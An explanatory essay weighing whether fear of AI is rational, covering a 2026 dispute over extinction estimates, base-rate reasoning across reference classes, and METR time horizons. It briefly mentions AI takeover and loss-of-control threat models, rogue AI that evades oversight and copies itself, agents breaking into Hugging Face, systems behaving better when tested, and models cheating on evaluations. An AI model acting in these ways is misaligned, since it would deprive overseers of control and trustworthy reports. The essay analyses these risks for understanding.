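# Is fear of AI justified, now and later this century? How to judge the threat and its timing

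## What is being feared, and what makes a fear rational

Fear of artificial intelligence covers many worries, from faulty software in a power grid to machines that escape human control and wipe out humanity. People have voiced the gravest of these worries for years. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, years of warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Whether it is rational to fear superintelligence, or the AI that already exists, depends on which harm a person has in mind, when it would arrive and how good the evidence for it is. People who argue about AI in public tend to leave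 at least one of these unspecified.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had passed 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

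Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values), had backed Coxon by the next day. In a reply reproduced in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. The figure is his own estimate, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly distinguishes it from a measurement or a company forecast.

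Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies, published a rebuttal on 10 September. Coxon had just told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that neither Cooper nor anyone else needs to worry about that scenario.

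Marcus and Hubinger contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Marcus's full title ends with "by 2030", while Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, so someone who thinks the danger falls mostly in the 2030s could agree with both. Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, and Manx Radio quotes Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low".

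Public opinion is just as hard to interpret. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research survey of 9 September, with roughly 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The question said "eventually", and "threaten" rather than "end", so a respondent could say yes and still agree with Marcus about 2030. Franzen also notes that a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, has accused Blue Rose of asking leading questions about AI.

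### Which outcome, and from what source

Hubinger's number is about extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, instead described a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This is usually called disempowerment, in which people lose control of most resources and decisions, with or without deaths. Permanent disempowerment, like extinction, counts as an existential catastrophe.

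A serious incident is much smaller. It may kill people or knock out essential services, but society recovers. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and still calls the mayhem worth fearing. Marcus told Cooper not to worry, then warned a month later that AI will cost human lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The two statements are consistent, since a technology can kill people without coming close to killing everyone.

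Writers easily confuse these outcomes. Newport has Anthropic employees saying that AI could kill "billions of people", though Hubinger's words were "all humans". A disaster that killed two billion people and left the survivors in charge would be neither extinction nor disempowerment. The distinction matters because an objection to one outcome may not apply to another. Marcus complains that he has never seen anyone explain, with any sophistication, how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting to destroy humanity to killing everyone. This is a real gap in the case for extinction, but it weakens Christiano's worry much less, because a system would not have to hunt down the last survivors on remote islands to take control of governments, money and supply lines.

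The same outcome can also have different sources. An AI adversary is an AI system that pursues aims against people's interests. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. In an accident, the system fails or does damage as a side effect, without any person or machine working against anyone. Franzen's fear is almost entirely about misuse; he worries about "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mixes these sources in one list, where a rogue AI that evades oversight and copies itself might also develop biological weapons for malicious people.

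Real events do not always fit one category either. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, many people thought machines were going rogue, but Newport blamed negligence. He compared the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. The label affects which remedy to choose. Police work and limits on access help against misuse, and better testing helps against accidents, but an adversarial AI may learn to pass the tests.

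### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Detectives look for means, motive and opportunity, and a threat assessment of an AI system considers three similar things: capability, propensity and opportunity. Capability is what the system can do. Propensity is how readily it takes harmful or unauthorised actions when it is able to. It replaces motive, with the advantage that an observer can count actions without first settling whether a machine wants anything. Opportunity is whatever in the system's circumstances lets it act, such as an internet connection, passwords, control of equipment, or overseers who fail to notice what it is doing or cannot switch it off.

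A threat needs all of these together. A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else endangers nobody, and neither does a hostile program on a computer that is disconnected and locked away.

Marcus's reply to Coxon addresses all three elements. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon (propensity). He says they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be (capability), and he finds it hard to believe that people would not simply unplug them (opportunity). Other sceptics focus on one element. Newport questions capability, arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that such machines may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models will not produce one. Franzen questions propensity. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value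 its existence, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with friendly AIs of comparable power. Yudkowsky and Soares, his main opponents, reject the premise that intelligence leads to goodwill.

These elements affect one another, so scoring each separately and multiplying the scores can mislead. A system that is good at hacking can create its own opportunities, which makes restricting its access less reassuring. A system that can detect that it is being tested may behave better during the test than afterwards. A low score on one element is most reassuring when it would stay low even if the others rose.

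### Fitting, warranted and useful fear

Even when a person has a definite threat in mind, their fear of it can be right or wrong in several ways. Philosophers of emotion commonly distinguish between fitting and warranted fear (Blatter 2024, *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*). A fear is fitting if its object really is dangerous, and warranted if the person's evidence supports it, even if that evidence is misleading. Whether the fear is useful or morally good is a separate question, which they treat as external to the emotion.

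Blatter's working definition of danger is a non-trivial probability of harm to something a person values, meaning a probability greater than zero and less than one. If the harm is practically impossible, there is nothing to fear. If it has certainly happened, sadness is more fitting than fear, and if it is certain to come, dread or despair may be more fitting.

Blatter's main example is a phone call. You have put a lot of money into one stock. Your broker calls, sounding shaken, and says the market has just crashed, and then your phone battery dies. You panic, and given what you know, the panic is warranted. But your money is already either lost or safe, and if it is safe, someone who knew that would say you had nothing to fear. In that case your fear was warranted but not fitting. Blatter leaves aside whether the fear is useful, which depends on what it makes you do. It is useful if it sends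 you to find a charger and learn the facts, and harmful if it makes you borrow a phone and sell sound shares at the bottom of the market.

The example also creates a problem for the usual definitions, which is the paradox in Blatter's title. Philosophers generally say that a fear is warranted when you are justified in thinking it fitting. In the phone case, you know the matter is already settled, so no objective chance of loss remains and you know your fear cannot be fitting. Your fear would then be unwarranted, which seems plainly wrong. Blatter avoids this by defining warrant first. On his account, fear is warranted if your evidence justifies a non-trivial degree of belief in the harm, and fitting if it would still be warranted with ideal information. He leaves open how ideal the information must be, but notes that if it included knowledge of the future, all fear of future events would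 be unfitting.

This ordering is convenient for AI because nobody can check today whether a fear about 2036 is fitting, but we can already inspect the evidence for it. Blatter's definition is limited, though, because it separates danger from no danger without distinguishing degrees of danger, so even a one-in-a-million chance would count. Most of the dispute over Hubinger's post is about whether the evidence supports a number as large as his.

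Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks the evidence supports no number at all for the risk of extinction from AI. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists during COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. When a head of alignment science says "10%", listeners take it for an expert measurement. Gold is right that the figure is a credence, meaning a degree of belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly notes that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would tolerate the same risk from a plane. But Gold also says that AI poses "serious risks", and without a number a reader cannot tell whether that means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. A rough credence at least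 lets other people see what they are disagreeing with.

A warning can be sincere without being justified. Some people suspected that the warnings were marketing, but Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which makes that suspicion hard to sustain in his case. This shows that he believes what he says, but not that his evidence is good, and Forlini complains that he offered the public no documents or specific examples by which to judge.

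Her larger complaint is that the post left readers anxious and told them nothing about what to do. Marcus goes further and argues that a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. Warnings and investment did grow together, but that does not establish that the warnings caused the investment. As some evidence on the other side, Maxwell reports that after the September posts Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligent AI. Even if Marcus were right about the money, a harmful fear can be a fear of something real. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it.

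### Two meanings of "now"

"Should we be afraid of AI now?" can mean "Is AI dangerous today?" or "Is it reasonable today to fear a danger that will come later?" A couple whose house stands forty metres from an eroding cliff are safe this winter. But if the cliff retreats by a metre and a half a year, they already have good reason to worry, and perhaps to reconsider major renovations.

Hubinger's position has this form. He rates the risk from present models as low and worries about AI that uses its own abilities to build smarter successors. The fact that today's chatbots are not about to exterminate people therefore doesn't refute him, and his 10% estimate is not a reason to fear those chatbots. AI differs from the cliff because surveyors can measure how fast a cliff is retreating, while people dispute how fast AI is approaching anything like superintelligence, and even whether it is heading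 there.

The answer for today also depends on which outcome is feared. Marcus and Newport both think there is already a danger of AI causing a serious incident. The interval between the two meanings may be short. Christiano spoke of the "very near term", and Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of AI potentially taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

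### Reading the numbers

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Blatter uses one for the broker's call, where the chance that you are harmed is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of harm if there is a crash. Christiano's argument, as Axios quotes it, has the same structure. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, most people could die.

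Some invented figures illustrate how such a chain works. Suppose there is a 25% chance of building superintelligence without better alignment, an 80% chance of losing control in that case, and a 50% chance that everyone then dies. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of extinction by this route. A sceptic who accepts the first two figures but cuts the last to 2% would put the chance of extinction at 0.4%, but the chance of permanently losing control would still be 20%.

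Conditions also get lost or added when people repeat an estimate. Hubinger attached no conditions to his figure, but Maxwell's opening sentence says he gave a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". That is a different claim, because it leaves out the chance that the safeguards will be in place.

A cumulative probability is the chance that something has happened by a given year. It can only stay level or rise as the year moves further off, so a figure with no end date means very little. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, it would be about 1% a year, which adds up to a little over 4% by the end of 2030 and more than half by 2100. But Hubinger thinks the danger is low now and will grow with the systems, so less of his 10% falls before 2030 than a constant risk would imply. That brings him even closer to Marcus on the date in Marcus's title.

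A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* gathers material for one. Arthur C. Clarke's computer HAL 9000 was due in 2001 and the murderous Skynet of *The Terminator* in 1997, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that personal computers would match the computing power of the human brain by 2020. The essay argues that people in general have an embarrassing record of crying wolf. Two of these examples are dates from science fiction, which nobody offered as forecasts, and calculating a rate would also require counting the comparable warnings that came true. If two in a hundred did, the base rate would be 2%, a reasonable starting point before looking at anything particular to AI. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which warnings are comparable.

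## Choosing a base rate

Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. Taking the outside view means starting from how often something happened in that class, then adjusting for what is special about the new case. Suppose a friend who cooks well is about to open a restaurant, and half of the restaurants that opened in town over the past decade closed within five years. A forecaster taking the outside view would start with a 50% chance of closure and lower it a little for the friend's cooking, while one taking the inside view would start with the cooking itself.

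People tend to prefer the inside view, and often do worse with it. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they_already knew what they needed to make an accurate prediction but didn't use it. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate when both are used with equal skill. Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for twenty years, found that the best of them typically start from a base rate and then adjust.

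There are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to calculate a base rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff therefore used events that the arrival of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence that surpasses people) might resemble. From these he estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction, and how much of the resources otherwise available to people it would control. He expects the existential risk to lie somewhere between the two estimates. Extinction is too narrow a measure of existential catastrophe because it leaves out permanent disempowerment, while control of resources is too broad because it includes AI that runs things to people's benefit.

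His estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For control of resources, they range from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and invites readers to change his weights. Most of the underlying estimates cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, so they match 2070 only if it appeared in about 2020. For anyone who expects it in 2040, less of the risk falls before 2070.

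### Species, asteroids, companies and cars

These are his fifty-year results for each class. The averages are weighted. For earlier inventions, the last column is the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

| Reference class | Extinction, lowest to highest | Extinction, average | Control of resources, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | no estimate |
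| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| States and companies | no estimate | no estimate | 20% |
| Product defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | no estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 30.5% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of a species far more capable than its neighbours. As humans spread across the world between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) and two-thirds of their genera (the broader groups to which species belong) died out soon after people reached them. If superhuman AI is to people as people were to mammoths, the base rate for extinction is 50% or higher.

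Humans are only one example, though. Other apes and monkeys are clever too, and Freitas-Groff knows of none that has driven other species extinct. Averaging the 50% figure for humans across all eight living great ape species lowers it to about 6%, and averaging across some 450 primate species lowers it to about 0.1%. He also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities into an ecosystem without being cleverer in every way. Each introduced predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores didn't raise it.

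People who worry about AI already rely on this comparison. Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The usual arguments that AI is dangerous also apply to intelligence in general. According to one of them, instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will all seek resources and try to preserve themselves. If that is true of machines, we should see it in clever animals too. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has noted that chimpanzees, though much more intelligent than mice, have never controlled the fate of mice.

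The obvious objection is that humans killed other animals by hunting them and spreading disease, which an AI might have no reason to do. Freitas-Groff answers that these are particular ways for a species to expand without regard to its neighbours, and that an AI could do the same by other means. This is reasonable, but his estimate also depends on how fast the AI acts. Humans took thousands of years to drive the megafauna extinct, so at that pace fifty years would bring almost no extinctions. He gives half the weight to an AI that acts at a biological pace, and sets the human-based estimates to zero for that case. He gives the other half to an AI whose pace depends on how much computing it does, which fits the whole human record into the same fifty years. Rejecting that second assumption removes nearly all the estimated risk in this class, at least before 2070.

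A second reference class contains threats with evidence-based estimates of the chance of human extinction, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. The highest estimate is only 0.056% over fifty years, and it comes from extrapolating the death tolls of biological attacks up to one that kills eight billion people. This class is a sensible comparison because the case for extinction by AI is mostly an argument, and the class shows what probabilities researchers reached when they quantified similar arguments. It also reflects how hard it is to kill everyone, whatever the cause.

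Freitas-Groff suspects that these figures are too low because, unlike an asteroid, an AI with goals might look for survivors. He adds that they might instead be too high, because scientists have confirmed that a large enough asteroid could cause human extinction, and nobody has confirmed this for AI.

States and companies can serve as a reference class because they combine many minds and can do things no individual can, which arguably makes them the only superhuman agents humans have encountered. Companies hold more than half of the world's assets, and government spending is about 44% of US GDP. The comparison is limited because states and companies consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly and get something back. Freitas-Groff takes no extinction rate from this class. He considered using the disappearance of minority languages but decided that it mostly reflects assimilation.

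Freitas-Groff ranks product defects second from last in usefulness, ahead only of the harm done by AI systems so far. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of American car models within fifty years of production, and about 8% over a defect that could kill. The chance of dying from recalled meat, the lowest figure on his list, is about two in ten billion. The highest figure is nearly three billion times the lowest because there is no natural threshold for how bad a defect must be before it resembles a catastrophe. Few AI incidents had killed anyone when he compiled his data, three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the incidents.

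### Counting frightening inventions

The estimate from earlier inventions takes little mathematics, and its result depends mainly on one human judgement. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine causing something like extinction. None of them did. How much should that lower our estimate of the chance that the next one will?

He starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about an unknown rate, such as how often a bent coin lands heads. With these settings it acts as though you had already seen half an extinction and half a survival, so before any real evidence the estimate is 50%. Each real case then adds one to the appropriate side. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is

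0.5 / (*n* + 1).

With seven threatening inventions this is 0.5/8, or about 6%, and with 81 it is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. These results are close to the top and bottom of his fifty-year range. A count of nine gives the 5% that he gets from counting broad categories of invention instead of single ones. The calculation uses no information about AI, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from deciding what to count. That means judging, for example, whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are two threats or one, and whether a sensible person in 1900 would have thought the aeroplane could cause human extinction. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these judgments are subjective.

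The result also depends on the starting point. A more sceptical person might begin at 1% and hold that view as firmly as if it came from fifty past cases (a Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior). Seven harmless inventions would then give about 0.9%, and 81 would give about 0.4%. The count now makes much less difference because the result depends mostly on the prior. Freitas-Groff thinks his own starting point of 50% probably makes the result an upper bound, since it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years humans have survived.

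Seven harmless cases are also very few. If each threatening invention had a 48% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still survive seven in a row about one time in a hundred. Eighty-one survivals are much stronger evidence, since by the same one-in-a-hundred standard they rule out any rate above about 5.5%.

### Two ways to take an average

After choosing the reference classes, a forecaster has to combine their rates, and the choice of average affects the result more than most of the data does. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is their sum divided by two, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. Freitas-Groff's average is 6.7% for newly dominant species and 0.0054% for known threats. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is about 3.35%, while the geometric mean is about 0.19%.

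The gap is wider across all of Freitas-Groff's extinction classes. The weighted arithmetic mean over fifty years is 3.75%, and the weighted geometric mean is 0.032%, more than a hundred times lower. The geometric mean is lower because very small values reduce it sharply, while the largest values dominate the arithmetic mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next smallest value in the class.

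Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean depends on what you are unsure about. If you think AI is like one of these classes but don't know which, the arithmetic mean is correct. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 6.7% or almost zero, the overall risk is about 3.3%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each class is a poor measurement of the same underlying number, with errors that can be tenfold in either direction. The first case seems closer to the dispute over AI, where people disagree about whether it resembles a new species or just another invention. That favours the arithmetic mean, which gives the higher figure, but the result then depends heavily on the weight given to the mammoth comparison.

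### Why control scores higher than extinction

Freitas-Groff was surprised that control of resources came out so much more likely than extinction. History explains part of the gap. Humans and their organisations have taken over much of the planet without exterminating most other species. People use about half of the world's land, while on current trends about 16% of mammal species will die out within a century. Inventions have also transformed the world several times without ending it. Forecasts of automation explain the rest. Freitas-Groff extends older estimates by the consultancy McKinsey to project that machines will do up to 69% of the work activities of 2017 within fifty years, though he warns that these extrapolations are naive.

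The comparison supports the view that people could lose control without dying out, the outcome Christiano described, but less strongly than the numbers make it seem. A company that lets AI run its warehouse and can switch it off tomorrow hasn't lost control of anything, but the work still counts towards the AI's share. The 5% to 60% range also mixes shares of a total, such as land or assets, with a probability for inventions. A 20% share of the economy is very different from a 20% chance of losing all of it, so the range is not a probability of disempowerment.

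### The record of failed doom

Sceptics often choose a different class, past predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces these back to the years after the First World War, when fear of ever more destructive weapons spread through politics and literature. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air power. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, by Palladium's estimate, and Europe rebuilt. People later feared that fallout would sterilise the planet, and then that soot from burning cities would block the sun and cause a nuclear winter. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the zoologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources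 and industrial poisons.

This pattern is real, and it is a good reason to be wary of treating widespread fear as evidence of danger. But it has several problems as a base rate. Palladium chose its cases to illustrate a thesis, and there is no equally careful list of dangers that people underrated, such as tobacco or lead in petrol. It is also unclear whether some of the predictions failed. Nuclear winter, for example, was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there has never been one. Palladium does have evidence against the nuclear winter models, since smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than they predicted. That shows a weakness in the models' physics, but it doesn't make nuclear winter a case of a predicted disaster that failed to happen.

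Other warnings did not come true partly because people acted on them. Palladium itself describes how rich countries required scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills in the 1970s, and how industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If a warning about AI leads to precautions that work, it too will seem unfounded afterwards.

Even if we set all that aside, the list names only about eight distinct techno-apocalypses. If we count all of them as complete failures, the Beta formula gives the next one a probability of 0.5/9, or nearly 6%, which is not reassuring. Getting a very low estimate requires a much longer list, which means adding religious prophecies. A thousand failed prophecies would bring the estimate down to about 0.05%. A Less Wrong contributor called taw, whom Yudkowsky was answering, did something similar by grouping belief in a coming technological "Singularity"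 with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claiming that such beliefs had never come true.

Ryan Briggs thinks failed prophets are relevant to AI because the story of AI doom closely matches messianic prophecy in a secular form. He made the case in a post that drew the reply *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. In the discussion that followed, he also called one answer to him underrated, which was that the risk might be real but so strange that people describe it using a story they already know. The resemblance is some evidence about why the idea spreads, but much weaker evidence about whether it is true, since a prophet who had a vision and an engineer who has watched a system escape its test environment arrived at their warnings in very different ways. Palladium accepts that each prediction needs its own evaluation.

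### Nobody records an extinction

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a more radical objection to the whole record. Every surviving civilisation will find that all predictions of its extinction have failed, however dangerous its world is, because nobody would be left to observe a correct one.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the effect with a toy model. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe occurs, and *Q* the chance that humans survive one. Suppose both are 10%, and imagine a thousand possible histories. In 900 of them there is no catastrophe. In the other 100 the catastrophe occurs, and people survive in ten. So 910 histories contain people who can look back, and only ten of those, about 1.1%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true rate is about nine times that. In general, the rate people see when they look back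 is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*), which falls to zero when nobody can survive.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) concluded that Earth's long survival cannot by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves in places that have survived. To avoid this bias, they used the ages of planets and Earth's fairly late formation, and still found with 99.9% confidence that external causes destroy a planet at most about once in a billion years.

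Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction is a mistake, because survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose there are a thousand calm planets, each with a 1% chance of a fatal eruption in every age, and a thousand violent ones where the chance is 50%. After ten ages, about 904 of the calm planets and about one of the violent ones still have life. Anyone alive then should be almost certain that their planet is calm. Ćirković's survivors do see fewer catastrophes than their world's true rate would predict, but they are also much more likely to live in a world where the rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

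Suppose there were *k* eruptions in *n* generations and life survived them all. If the chance of an eruption in each generation is *p*, and the chance of surviving one is *q*, the probability of that history is proportional to *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*. Because *q*^*k* doesn't contain *p*, it doesn't affect which value of *p* the evidence favours. You can therefore estimate the rate from the record just as you would estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses.

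Thomas thinks our existence at this late date is like a fishing net that somebody designed to catch every fish in a pond. If the net's holes are six inches wide, they are evidence that the pond has no small fish. He says the opposite view is tempting because an ordinary net with such wide holes would catch only large fish whether or not the pond had small ones. His argument requires treating our existence as ordinary evidence, which Tegmark and Bostrom would not accept. But if survival carried no information, the estimate in the calculation about inventions would, oddly, stay at 50% after seven harmless inventions, or even 81.

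Even if Thomas is wrong, the selection effect matters less for AI than its defenders hope, because it hides only events that leave no observers. Ehrlich's famines would have left plenty of witnesses, and so would a machine takeover that left people alive. If the world were full of threats that nearly always kill everyone, we should also expect a few near misses in the record, and there are few signs of them. The long natural record, however, gives little reassurance about AI, because early humans survived volcanoes and asteroids but never faced AI. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) deliberately leaves out man-made risks, because only natural ones come with many thousands of years of data.

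### Is any class close enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these classes. An insurer can predict car accidents because past drivers closely resemble the next one, and changing the dataset might move the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to predict this way. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but Tetlock has defended treating it as one of a wider group, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much harder still. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution contain no information about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

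They make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, and we can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. We have no comparable theory for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a good reference class as a matter of degree, which seems right but limits what they can conclude. A poor reference class justifies a wide range, such as Freitas-Groff's, but not a low number. The objection also applies to sceptics. Anyone who says AI is too unusual for the extinction of mammoths to be relevant can't then reassure people with the failed predictions of Ehrlich and the prophets. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to using such figures in public policy, where a number needs stronger support than it does in private judgement.

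Yudkowsky has a related complaint about "reference class tennis", in which people argue by picking different reference classes. taw classed the Singularity with failed prophecies. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could reply with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that everything is about to change. Whatever happens, one of them can say afterwards that his class was the right one. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) adds that once models can draft an academic paper in an afternoon, historical base rates for what one person can achieve stop applying. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether to raise or lower an estimate of extinction.

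Yudkowsky's test for when the outside view works is more useful than reference class tennis. It requires many past cases, and a new case that differs from them no more than they differ from each other. The students' essays met this test, so their average could serve as the forecast without further argument. Four jumps in economic growth over 600 million years do not meet it, and Yudkowsky objects to people who cite them, call further argument a bias, and close the discussion. Hanson replied that he had gone on arguing about the details for years. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum and thinks what matters is how well-grounded a person's concepts are.

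Freitas-Groff accepts most of this. He says that reference classes should only start the discussion, and that some remain more plausible than others however many people propose. He also thinks the exercise is useful because it exposes what each side has to believe, which is his strongest reply. Among his extinction estimates, only those from the megafauna and from recalled car models reach 50%. Manufacturers recalled most of those models over defects that could not kill even a driver, so anyone who cites history for a risk that high is relying on the megafauna. Anyone who puts the risk below one in 10,000 has to explain why AI, which may have goals, is no more dangerous than an asteroid. None of the classes passes the barrel test, so an average of them is a poor final estimate.

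To adjust a base rate for new evidence, Freitas-Groff suggests multiplying the odds by how much likelier the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. For the first ten years of superhuman AI, his arithmetic mean gives a base rate of about 1%, and his geometric mean gives about 0.007%. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within a decade. To get from 1% to 10%, you need evidence about eleven times likelier in a dangerous world than in a safe one. To get there from 0.007%, you need evidence about 1,600 times likelier. In both cases, you have to assume that superhuman AI already exists. Evidence that strong will have to come from studying AI itself.

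## Measuring the gap between AI and human abilities

Researchers measure the capability gap between an AI system and a skilled person by giving both the same task. A capability gap can also mean the difference between what AI can do and what it would need to do to overpower human institutions such as governments, armies and banks. Nobody has a comparable test for that gap, and being good at tasks doesn't automatically bring power.

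### How a time horizon works

The best-known measure of AI against skilled people is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Earlier tests mostly asked questions that few people could answer, and models soon did well on them but still did poorly on other tasks. In an interview by Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein says that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems but often failed at chores slightly harder than booking a flight. The length of a task roughly indicates how many steps a system must get right in a row.

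The researchers calculate a horizon using a set of tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of thirty times its original speed.

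METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours.

The AI then attempts each of the same tasks several times. Software scores the results, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff review suspicious runs in case the model has cheated.

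The last step is to fit a curve. It predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

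Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, *b* is about 0.86. The model would then complete about 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks lasting 5.4 hours, and 17% of tasks that take a person a month of work. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, so the eight-minute figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks when a task demands high reliability.

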